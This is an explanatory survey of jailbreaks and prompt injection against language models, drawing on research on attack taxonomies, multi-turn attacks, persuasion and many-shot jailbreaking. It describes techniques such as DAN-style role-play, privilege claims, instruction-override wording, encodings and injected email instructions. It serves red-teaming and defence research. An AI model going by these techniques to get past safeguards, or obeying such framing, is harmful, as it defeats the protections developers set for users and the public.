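# Prompt-level attacks on language models and their use in red teaming

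## What a prompt-level attack is and how red teaming uses it

A prompt-level attack is a readable message, or a series of messages, that someone writes to make a language model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. It is one kind of jailbreak, which is any input that gets such output from a model. Some people write jailbreaks out of curiosity or to misuse the model. Developers and researchers also write them as part of red teaming, which means attacking a system, with its owner's consent or to make it safer, in order to find its failures before others do. The term "red teaming" dates from the Cold War, when a red team played the Soviet side in American war games, and it came to language models through computer security.

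### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model begins as a program trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of internet text. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the usual next steps in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Developers fine-tune the model on a small, high-quality set of ideal assistant replies. People then compare alternative replies, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people prefer. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model so that the reward model scores its replies higher. If the ideal and preferred replies to dangerous requests are refusals, the chat model learns to refuse such requests.

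None of these steps reliably removes what the model learned from the internet text. NIST notes that attackers can target the later training to recover the capabilities it was meant to curb, and a jailbreak does this through the input alone.

Developers decide which requests their models should refuse, and their choices differ. NIST therefore defines the attacker's goal of "misuse enablement" without naming any topic, as getting round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. Similarly, a harmful completion is an output that the developer meant the model to refuse to produce, so the same text could be a harmful completion from one company's model and an ordinary answer from another's.

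*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. This works well for openly malicious requests but is brittle when the wording obscures the intent, as it does in many prompt-level attacks. OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might ask the same question whether they were planning a July 4 party or building explosives.

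With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI switched to a method that grades the output instead. The model should help as far as the safety policy allows, which may mean giving a high-level answer without actionable details. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that the model was safer on dual-use prompts than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and that its remaining failures were less severe. The new method makes attacks harder to score because a reply that is not a refusal may be what the developer intended. Whoever decides whether an attack succeeded therefore has to read what the reply contains.

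### The attack as a formal problem

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, put the attacker's task in one line:

find P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R ~ q_T(P)

P is the prompt and R is the response, both of them sequences of tokens. T is the target model, the model under attack. The function q_T takes any sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The expression R ~ q_T(P) means that the response is a random draw: the model picks one token at a time, each conditioned on the prompt and on the tokens already picked. The probability of a whole response with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on is therefore a product:

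q_T(r₁ | P) × q_T(r₂ | P, r₁) × q_T(r₃ | P, r₁, r₂) × …

JUDGE takes the prompt and the response and returns 1 if the pair counts as a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The objective O, which does not appear in the formula, is the content the attacker wants from the target. It guides both how prompts are written and how responses are judged.

Since R is a random draw, a prompt P has some probability of success and can fail several times before it works. Chao and colleagues removed most of this variation by setting the target's temperature, which controls the randomness of the draw, to zero. Where variation remains, an attacker can resend the same prompt, up to the query budget, which is the number of times the attack may call the target model.

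Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences, use a slightly different and safer definition of success. The attacker transforms a plain request that the model would normally refuse, P_harm, into a jailbreak prompt, P_j, and the target returns a response, R_t. The attack succeeds if Judge(R_t, P_harm) = true. The judge compares the response with the original request and is not given the rewritten one. Suppose that an attacker recasts a request for working instructions as a request for a short story, and the model writes a harmless story. A judge that compared the story with the rewritten prompt would find that the model complied, even though the attacker got none of the instructions. Chao and colleagues give their judge the rewritten prompt for context and rely on the objective O to keep the verdict on topic, although they also allow for a judge that is given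 only the response.

An attack also counts as successful only if the model would normally refuse P_harm. Otherwise, any wording an attacker put around a request that the model answers when asked plainly would count as a success.

### Prompt-level and token-level attacks

Chao and colleagues divide jailbreaks into two classes. Prompt-level attacks are meaningful text that works like social engineering, which deceives people with a plausible story. In token-level attacks, a program optimises individual tokens, and the result is often gibberish to a human reader. Three years later, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) make the same distinction in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*. In the token-level attack they study, the program appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing the string to make the response more likely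 to open with a phrase of agreement.

In 2023, prompt-level attacks required human creativity and labour, while token-level attacks required hundreds of thousands of queries per request. Chao and colleagues wrote a program to produce readable attacks without the labour, often with fewer than twenty queries.

This division conflates whether a person can read the attack with what unit the attacker edits. The two properties usually coincide, but not always. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) studies meaningful text in which unrelated words replace one or two of the original ones, and describes its approach as bridging the two classes. The approach is closer to a prompt-level attack, because a person can read every sentence, even if some are odd, and no program optimises the choice of tokens.

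Other attacks are harder to classify. Xu and colleagues label 34 published attacks by level: 23 as prompt-level, eight as token-level and three as both. The three labeled as both belong to a group of methods that search using a model's output scores or gradients. According to NIST, such a search can produce readable text if the attacker requires the result to have low perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it a high probability. Xu and colleagues' labels evidently depend more on the unit an attack edits than on whether people can read the result. They mark as token-level some attacks that only reorder text or insert separators, even though they say a human can still follow the meaning, and they mark a cipher-based attack as prompt-level, although hardly anyone can read a cipher without decoding it.

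So the distinction works well for typical attacks but poorly for unusual ones. In practice, it helps to consider whichever property matters for the purpose at hand. A filter that blocks improbable text can stop gibberish but will tend to let fluent prose through, however it was produced. The resources an attack requires depend instead on the search used to find it. Both classes are input-space attacks, which change only what goes into the model, whereas tampering attacks change its activations or weights.

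### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A prompt injection can look much like a jailbreak, and people often confuse the terms. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, usually to get content that could harm the public. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the intent of the user, who loses data or finds that the system has sent emails without permission.

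The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, uses a different test. He requires an application that combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from elsewhere, so that the model receives both in one stream. The name comes from SQL injection, in which untrusted input ends up inside a database command. A user who types an overriding instruction into a translation app has carried out a prompt injection by Willison's test, even with no third party involved, but looks more like a jailbreaker by the test of Nasr and colleagues.

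An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short post on that edition. The 2025 edition places jailbreaks under a broader heading, "direct prompting attack", which covers any attack the primary user makes through queries. In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks through a document or web page that they control and that the model will read.

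Injection and jailbreaking overlap somewhat under any classification scheme. Many chat products keep part of their safety rules in a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the application joins to the user's text. Overriding those rules is both an injection and a jailbreak. A third party can also plant jailbreak wording in a web page that the model reads.

For red teaming, it is more useful to distinguish attacks by who is working against whom, because that determines what the judge should look for. In Willison's example, an email assistant receives a message containing an instruction to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. A model would have no reason to refuse the instruction based on its content, and it would be proper if the assistant's owner had typed it. A detector trained only on jailbreaks could easily miss it.

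### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access to generated text only, the attacker submits P and sees the response R. With black-box access and output scores, the attacker also sees values of q_T, the probabilities or raw scores that the model assigns to possible tokens. With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and weights, can observe internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter any output.

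The boundaries are less clear in deployed services. NIST uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge of a model and notes that services differ in how much control they give users over generation and in whether they return probabilities. A service that withholds probabilities is modestly harder to attack.

Prompt-level attacks usually need only the text of the target model's replies. Most of the methods that Xu and colleagues survey are of this kind, and anyone with a public chat window can try them. Attacks that need gradients require white-box access to a model's weights, so Chao and colleagues could run their token-level comparison on only two of their seven target models. An attacker without the target's weights can still develop an attack on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works on a model other than the one it was made for.

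A developer's own red team can look inside the model even when the team chooses to imitate an ordinary user. If the attacker in a test is weak, the result mostly reflects the attacker's weakness rather than the strength of the defence. Nasr and colleagues think that a test of a defence should assume a strong attacker who knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power, which is the standard assumption in computer security.

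### From a list of requests to a repaired model

A red teaming pipeline usually starts with a list of harmful requests. Chao and colleagues used 100 from the JailbreakBench benchmark, ten in each of ten categories such as physical harm and disinformation. Yona and colleagues drew on AdvBench, which has 520. A fixed list lets different teams test the same requests, but they will miss any kind of harm that isn't on it.

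The prompts can come from human writers, archives of known jailbreaks, a token-level search, or a language model that writes attack prompts, called the attacker model. In Chao and colleagues' program, the attacker model proposes a prompt, the target responds, and the judge scores the pair. If the attack fails, the prompt, response and score go back to the attacker model, which tries again until it succeeds or reaches the limit on attempts. The attacker model receives the full history of attempts, but the target receives only the current prompt.

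The target needs an exact description. Chao and colleagues gave the version of every model and used the default system prompts where these were available. A deployed product may also contain a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. The classifier may block a prompt that works on the model alone, so the model and the product need separate tests.

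The judge may be a person, a rule-based program or another model, and its errors directly affect the results. The red team logs every attempt with the request, prompt, response and verdict. The log should include failed attempts, because the success rate can't be calculated without them.

The simplest use of the log is evaluation. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or harmful requests for which the judge records a success. The two shares can differ widely. If 100 requests get ten attempts each, and 30 attempts succeed across 25 of the requests, the rate is 3% per attempt and 25% per request. Chao and colleagues report the share of requests, which is the relevant measure when an attacker needs only one success. NIST cautions that such evaluations can underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find, and that they describe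 a model at one moment.

Developers can also use the log to see where a defence might help. Xu and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act: filtering the input, strengthening the system prompt, fine-tuning the model, intervening while it generates text, and filtering the output. Successful prompts in the log can serve as examples for an input filter, and the harmful responses as examples for an output filter.

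Developers can also train on the log. In adversarial training, they pair attack prompts with the replies the model should have given and fine-tune the model on those pairs. The same prompts are then a poor test of the fine-tuned model, because it may have learned to recognise little besides them. Nasr and colleagues object more generally to testing defences on fixed collections of published jailbreaks, which worked on earlier models. They argue for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs or tunes against the particular defence being tested.

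## What collected attack prompts contain and how they are delivered

Published jailbreaks are the best available record of what attackers write, though they are a poor test of a new defence. Researchers have gathered them from public forums, supervised exercises and one another's papers, and have sorted them into families. The families differ between studies, but most describe one of four parts of an attack: the request itself, the framing around it, the form in which the attacker writes it, and the surrounding context.

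### Three attempts at sorting attacks

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. About 9% of these (1,405) were jailbreak prompts. The researchers identified these mainly by the tags users had attached. To check the labels, three people labelled a random sample of 400 prompts, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly.

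To group jailbreak prompts into families, Shen and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into each of the others. They linked prompts that were similar enough, then ran a clustering algorithm that found 131 clusters of prompts, which the paper calls "communities". Only 11 contained nine or more prompts. Because the measure compares characters and not meanings, a cluster consists of prompts copied or edited from one another. Two prompts that express the same idea in different words would probably end up in separate clusters.

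In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small language model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included getting the model to give physically dangerous information, show gender bias, and reveal a hidden word from its system prompt. Only some of them involved harmful content. The students produced 1,364 conversations, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them. The researchers combined categories from earlier papers with what they saw in these conversations to define seven families of techniques, with subtypes, and labelled each conversation by hand with every technique it contained.

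Xu and colleagues sorted 34 attack methods from the research literature, not collected prompts, into seven types. Nine methods search for a prompt using the model's output scores or gradients. Eight use a human-designed strategy, such as a persona or a persuasive argument. Six have another language model write the prompts, and five steer the target model over several turns. Three exploit a weakness of particular models, such as poor handling of some languages, two make small edits to the surface of the text, and one mutates a stock of complete prompts.

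These types are based on different properties of an attack. "Strategy" describes what a prompt contains, "multi-round" describes how the attacker delivers it, and the types based on scores or on another language model describe how someone found it. A persuasive prompt that a language model wrote and sent over several turns would fit three of them. Xu and colleagues classify such cases by their dominant mechanism.

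*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, a second survey from 2026 by Hong, Wu and colleagues, covers 272 studies and gives each method every label that applies. It also separates what the attacker does from the model weakness the attack exploits. The two surveys can classify the same attack differently. Xu and colleagues classify DeepInception, which nests fictional scenes inside one another, as a multi-round attack, while Hong and colleagues associate it with role-play and ran it as a single message.

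The labels are also hard to apply. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded, leaving out the model's final reply, and asked it to name the techniques. It identified on average 22% of the families that human annotators had marked, and 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. This may partly reflect GPT-5's limitations, but counts of how common each family is clearly depend a good deal on who does the labelling.

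### The parts of an attack

The categories of the two seven-part schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Part | Giarrusso and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Impersonation and fiction; privilege escalation; persuasion; most goal conflict | Most strategy-based attacks |
| Form | Encoding and obfuscation; most cognitive overload | Shuffle-based; flaw-based; some strategy-based |
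| Surrounding context | Data poisoning | Multi-round |
| None (how someone found the prompt) | Automatic attacks, which they keep outside the seven families | Based on output scores, on another language model, or on templates |

Neither scheme sorts prompts by the underlying request, so the table has no row for it. Shen and colleagues did vary the request, using a test set of 390 questions that they wrote with GPT-4's help. It had 30 questions for each of 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited at the time, from malware to legal opinions. GPT-3.5 answered these questions about 41% of the time when asked plainly, so many of them did not need a jailbreak. In Giarrusso and colleagues' exercise, students made a request with no technique in 110 conversations, and seven succeeded.

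Framing changes what the request seems to be for, or who seems to be asking. Fiction and role-play are the most common kind, appearing in 696 of the 1,364 student conversations (51%). The attacker may assign the model a character, place the request in a story or a joke, or present it as part of academic research. Shen and colleagues' earliest and most widespread cluster, called "Basic", consists of variants of the "DAN" prompt, which asks ChatGPT to play a character to whom its rules supposedly do not apply. Other clusters use a fictional world, a claimed exception to the usual ethical rules, or two characters who contradict each other.

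Attackers can invoke authority in two ways. They may claim authority over the model, for instance by asserting that it is running in a privileged mode, which Giarrusso and colleagues call privilege escalation. Or they may cite an outside authority, such as an expert who supposedly endorses the request. Giarrusso and colleagues classify this second approach as persuasion, along with apparent evidence, flattery, appeals to past cooperation, urgency, threats and repetition.

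The "goal conflict" family, present in 624 conversations, relies more on instructions than on a story. The attacker gives the model instructions for its answer that conflict with refusing, such as telling it to disregard earlier instructions or setting it a legitimate goal alongside the harmful one.

Framing a request can also make a model refuse it. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 would write political campaign emails when asked plainly but declined when the same request came inside one of the jailbreak prompts, because the character it was playing had a different purpose.

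The form of an attack is how the request is written. Attackers misspell words, break them up, replace them with synonyms, translate the request into a language in which the model has had little safety training, or put it into a code or cipher. They may also turn it into a different task, such as a mathematics problem, a programming exercise, or fragments for the model to reassemble. Giarrusso and colleagues divide these techniques between "encoding and obfuscation" and "cognitive overload", but the categories overlap because attacks often combine hidden wording with a distracting task.

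Changing the form of a request can make an attack fail, since the target has to recover the request before it can answer it. Hong and colleagues ran 16 attacks on 11 models with the same 100 harmful requests and measured how often a model gave a harmful answer to the plain request but not to the rewritten one. This happened in 20.3% of cases on the five small models they ran themselves and in 4.2% of cases on the six models they reached through an online service. One of the small models, Ministral-8B, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but, on average, to only 24.8% of the rewritten ones. The researchers found examples in which a model had failed to parse reversed or code-like text. Heavily disguised requests may therefore become more useful to attackers as models get better at decoding them, and a low attack success rate on a small model may reflect failure to understand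 the requests more than refusal to answer them.

The surrounding context is everything the model reads besides the request. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides a full prompt into the system prompt and the user prompt, and the user prompt into an instruction, worked examples, a query and any supplied documents. Ordinary users control most of the user prompt, so an attacker can supply many invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, plant false premises, or gradually make a conversation more harmful. Giarrusso and colleagues group all three under "data poisoning", which is confusing because the term usually refers to tampering with a model's training data.

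Attackers usually combine these parts. In the student exercise, the seven families appeared 2,296 times across 1,364 conversations. Shen and colleagues' "Advanced" cluster mixes claims of privilege, instructions to ignore earlier instructions, deception about what the model knows, and a demand that it always answer. Prompts in this cluster average 934 tokens, compared with 426 in the "Basic" cluster.

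### Delivery routes

An attacker who sends one message controls the exact text the model receives from the user. They can prepare the message in advance, share it with others and, if it fails, send it again in a new chat, which contains no trace of the failed attempt. All of Shen and colleagues' prompts are reusable in this way. However, the attacker cannot react to the model partway through.

A conversation gives the attacker that chance. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, write out the difference between the two routes. Let C be the system prompt and any other fixed text, P₁ to Pₙ the attacker's messages, and R₁ to Rₙ the model's replies. The last reply in a conversation is

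Rₙ = LLM(C, P₁, R₁, P₂, R₂, …, Pₙ)

and the reply to a single message with the same content is

R = LLM(C, P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ)

The second line lacks only the model's own earlier replies. A conversation helps the attacker because each reply becomes part of the context for the next one, and the attacker can read it before writing another message. But the attacker doesn't control what the replies contain, and a refusal or a change of subject also becomes part of the context.

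An attack can be spread over several messages, none of which has to look harmful on its own. Crescendo, a well-known example, begins with innocuous questions and escalates. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that by the end of such a conversation, models internally represent their own harmful answers as closer to benign text than to harmful text. *Speak Easy* (Chan, Ri and colleagues, 2025) reports that even simple interactions with several steps and several languages easily produce informative and actionable answers.

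People use "multi-turn" loosely, without separating turns in a conversation from repeated attempts. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) lists the program by Chao and colleagues among multi-turn attacks because it refines its prompt over many rounds, but each round is a new conversation in which the target sees one message. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) studies invented dialogues that the attacker submits in a single call to the model. The target sees several turns, although no conversation took place. This method requires an interface that accepts a ready-made history, and it lets the attacker control the model's supposed replies as well as the user's messages.

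Attacks can also arrive in text that the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The attacker is often a third party who controls the content of one document but not the user's request, the system prompt or when the model reads the document, and who may never see the reply. Most of these attacks are indirect prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences for agents that use tools and got past all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%. A user can also deliver an attack this way by uploading a file that contains instructions, and that attack may well be a jailbreak.

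Attackers can also put text in images when a model accepts them. Giarrusso and colleagues class this as "embedded prompting", along with the use of code comments and data fields, because in each case the attacker hides instructions inside something that looks harmless. Using an image gives the attacker control over where the words appear, and a filter that checks only typed text will miss them. An image of readable words is still a prompt-level attack, but one whose pixels a program has optimised is closer to a token-level attack, because a person would find nothing to read in it. Spoken words in an audio file would presumably work much like words in an image, but the three collections consist of text and provide no evidence of this.

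### One message compared with several turns

Several studies report that attacks spread over a conversation succeed more often than attacks sent in a single message. These results are hard to interpret because a five-turn conversation gives the attacker five opportunities. A fair comparison would also allow five single-message attempts.

*AutoAdv* (2025), which tested a program that revises its approach after each reply, illustrates the problem. The program succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% of the time with one. Suppose that the attacker had instead sent five separate messages, each in a new chat. If every request had the same 35% chance of success each time, at least one of the five messages would succeed with probability

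1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.88

or 88%, slightly more than the program achieved with a conversation. If, at the other extreme, 35% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, five messages would do no better than one. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the true figure would fall somewhere between 35% and 88%. The conversations may have helped a great deal or hardly at all.

*MultiBreak* (2026) made a closer comparison by taking the harmful goals from a set of multi-turn dialogues, having a program write single-message attacks for the same goals, and comparing success rates on one attempt each. The dialogues succeeded more often, but a different program had written the single messages, so the gap could reflect the quality of the writing. The study also grouped its dialogues by the number of turns a successful jailbreak had needed, which suggests that the dialogues had already worked against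 some model before the comparison.

Ha and colleagues held the content fixed and got nearly the opposite result. They started with Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a dataset of 537 successful conversations written by professional red teamers. They used simple formatting rules to merge the attacker's messages in each conversation into one, and tested both versions on four models. The single messages succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points.

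This comparison favours the single message in two ways. The researchers converted each conversation by three different rules and kept the highest of the three scores, while the original conversation got only one score. The attackers had also written their messages in response to a live model, and a replayed conversation cannot adjust to a new model's replies. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an attack needs a real exchange, because much of what made these conversations work evidently survived the removal of the model's replies.

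Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found a large gap in the other direction. On gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, Crescendo obtained a nearly complete harmful answer for 56% of 50 requests, compared with 8% for a set of single-message jailbreaks written by people. But the two attacks share little text, and Crescendo calls the target several times per attempt. The researchers' own invented dialogues, which a program had improved over many attempts, reached 90% on the same model. The attacker sends each dialogue in a single call, so this result suggests that a conversational context can help without a live conversation.

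The most careful study of budgets, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), compares multi-turn attacks only with one another. It tested five published attacks on 159 harmful requests under two sets of rules. The generous rules kept each attack's original settings and let it exchange up to 50 messages with the target. The strict rules allowed at most ten messages and three retries per turn, with no starting over. Some attacks did much worse under the strict rules. Against GPT-4o, the success rate of ActorBreaker, which can switch between several lines of approach, fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, while Crescendo's rose from 74.2% to 79.3%.

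The ranking of the attacks also changed. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack had the highest success rate in the generous comparison, at 81.1%, and Crescendo had the lowest, at 24.1%. Under the strict rules, with three judges required to agree on each success, Chain of Attack dropped to 11.3% and Crescendo only to 18.3%. Much of the attack strength reported in earlier papers therefore came from how much searching the attack could do and how lenient its judge was.

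Zhang and colleagues also swapped components between attacks and found that the method of writing the messages mattered most. The two attacks that held up best generate each message in response to the previous reply, while the other three use messages planned in advance. This is some evidence that reacting to the target is useful within a conversation. The study had no single-message attacks, so it doesn't establish that a conversation works better than the same number of separate messages. To settle that question, a study would need to use the same writer, the same number of calls to the target and the same judge for both approaches, and none of these studies did.

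### What collections leave out

People tend to share a prompt because they think it works. In Shen and colleagues' data, prompts in the 11 large clusters circulated for 208 days on average, compared with 42 days for those in the small clusters. The researchers suspect that effective prompts attract copies and variants, while others disappear soon after being posted. The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset is even more selective because it contains only successful conversations.

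Giarrusso and colleagues kept the failed conversations as well as the successful ones, so their data show how often each technique worked. Fiction and role-play succeeded in 15.1% of the conversations that used it, and data poisoning in 17.2%. Role-play appears in 105 of the 185 successful conversations and data poisoning in only 34, because the students tried role-play far more often. A list of successes alone could therefore make role-play look about three times as effective. Hong and colleagues ask researchers to publish failed runs too, because these often expose the limits of a technique.

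A sample that includes failed attempts can still be unrepresentative. The students had two hours each, worked mostly in Italian and attacked one small model. One task, breaking an arbitrary rule in the system prompt, had a 48% success rate, which raised the overall figures. Samples from other groups of writers would be skewed in other ways. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), for example, studied how 92 people with varied backgrounds write jailbreak prompts.

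A larger collection does not solve the problem either. Hong and colleagues assembled JailbreakDB, which they believe is the largest public collection of jailbreak prompts, with 445,752 prompts from 48 sources. Its "jailbreak" label covers plain harmful requests as well as disguised ones, and a separate column marks which prompts use some technique. Many of the sources are datasets or the output of attack programs, so the number of prompts in a family partly reflects how many a program generated.

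Shared prompts may also differ from what people type in private. Shen and colleagues found that shared jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, and grew longer during 2023. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real conversations with jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than those without. Length and complexity are different measures, so both findings can be true. Perhaps people who write a prompt for others to reuse put more into it than people who want one answer.

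Some users also kept jailbreak prompts out of the public record on purpose. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 did so only once, which suggests that most were amateurs, but more committed users could be secretive. One large cluster of prompts, "Anarchy", began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord discussions, the researchers found users asking one another to keep the prompts off public platforms so that the prompts would escape detection.

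## Experiments on why the prompts work

An attack prompt can succeed for reasons its writer never considered. To find those reasons, researchers change one thing at a time, such as a sentence in the prompt or a value inside the model, and check whether the model refuses. Much of this work builds on two explanations from *Jailbroken* by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023).

### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

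One explanation for why these prompts work is what Wei and colleagues call "competing objectives". A chat model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusal conflict with the other two. To refuse, the model might then have to ignore an innocent-looking instruction or continue a text in a way that would be very improbable in its original training data. Training creates part of this conflict. The training objective for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, rewarded replies that people preferred but also penalised the model for drifting from the base model, which had no safety training.

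The other explanation is "mismatched generalisation". Developers train a model on far more varied text than they use for safety training, so it learns to understand some kinds of input without learning to refuse requests written that way. For example, a model may be able to read a request in an unusual encoding that looks nothing like the requests it learned to refuse.

If attacks work because goals compete, removing the conflict and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged should make them fail. If they work because safety training has gaps, attacks that use unusual input should work only on models that can interpret that input, and training a model against one kind of attack should leave it vulnerable to others.

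Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo on 32 harmful requests from the developers' red teaming. They used up to 30 versions of each request, including the plain one, and judged the answers by hand.

To test for conflict, the researchers used an attack with an instruction to open the reply with an agreeable phrase. It succeeded on 22% of requests with GPT-4. When they replaced the phrase with a neutral greeting, the rate fell to 6%, close to the 3% for plain requests. Another attack, which forbids the usual wording of a refusal, succeeded on 25% of requests, and on none when the researchers reversed its rules. These results fit the prediction, but the drop from 22% to 6% is only five requests, and the reversed rules encourage apologies, so they do more than remove the conflict. The agreeable phrase never worked on Claude, so the comparison provides no evidence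 about that model.

The results for encoded text only partly support mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't follow them. Its replies were unclear 91% of the time and harmful 3% of the time. GPT-4 could follow them, and it gave harmful answers to 34%. The attack therefore needed a capable model, as predicted. But GPT-4 refused the other 66%, so its safety training carried over to much of this input. When only the request was encoded and the answer was in plain English, the success rate was 9%, so unfamiliar input can't fully explain the attack's success.

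Claude v1.3 provides better evidence of gaps in safety training. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and role-play attacks that worked on GPT-4 for at least half of the requests almost always failed on Claude. It even refused a harmless question in the same framing. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one attack got a harmful answer from Claude.

Wei and colleagues could not see either company's training data or model weights, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect. They also used the two explanations to design many of their attacks, and the success of those attacks shows that the explanations are useful to an attacker, not necessarily that they are correct.

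### Persuasion with matched controls

If models learn to cooperate from human text and feedback, ordinary social pressure might also weaken their refusals. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Call Me A Jerk*, using 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. They wrote a pair of prompts for each of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, one using the principle and one without it. In the authority pair, the user said that either a famous AI developer or someone who knew nothing about AI had assured them the model would help. Each prompt asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesise a restricted substance. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

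A larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), dropped the insult and kept the drug request. It covers Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. These are smaller, cheaper models, and their developers have since released newer ones. The researchers chose six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type:

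3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500 = 126,000

Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

| Principle | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (an easier request first) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% |
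| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (little time left) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour done) | 24% | 31% |

Because the two prompts in each pair are so similar, the experiment gives good evidence that the persuasive wording caused the increase, but weaker evidence that persuasion makes a good jailbreak. The controls range from 19% to 57% with the same models and substances, so incidental wording mattered more than most of the principles did. The published example of the commitment control is the plain question, which got 47%. Four of the seven persuasive prompts did worse than that, apparently including the one that used flattery.

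Meincke and colleagues ran a pilot and kept substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This made changes easier to detect, but it limited the study to measuring persuasion on borderline requests. We can't tell from it whether the same wording would work on requests that a model always refuses.

In the condition that tests commitment, the strongest principle, the model first answers an easier question about a related substance. That answer stays in the conversation as an example of compliance, which could be enough to change the model's next reply without anything like a wish to be consistent.

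### Many examples in one prompt

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested such examples on a much larger scale. Their work at Anthropic used a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on requests for violent or deceptive content, while 256 worked consistently. On a separate set of questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

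The number of examples, n, affected the probability of a harmful response in a regular way:

−E[log P(harmful response)] = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability, which falls as the response becomes more likely. C sets how unlikely the response is at the start, α sets how quickly adding examples makes it more likely, and K is a lower limit that remains however many examples are added. If K is zero, the relationship is a power law, which is a straight line on log-log axes.

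Suppose, with invented numbers, that C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The left side is then 8/√n, so quadrupling the number of examples halves it.

| Examples | Negative log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

An attack can therefore seem ineffective with a few examples even though its success rate will rise predictably as more are added. Suppose that safety training doubles C to 16. The attacker can still reach 37%, but needs 256 examples instead of 64. If training instead raised K to 1, the probability could never exceed 37%, however long the prompt.

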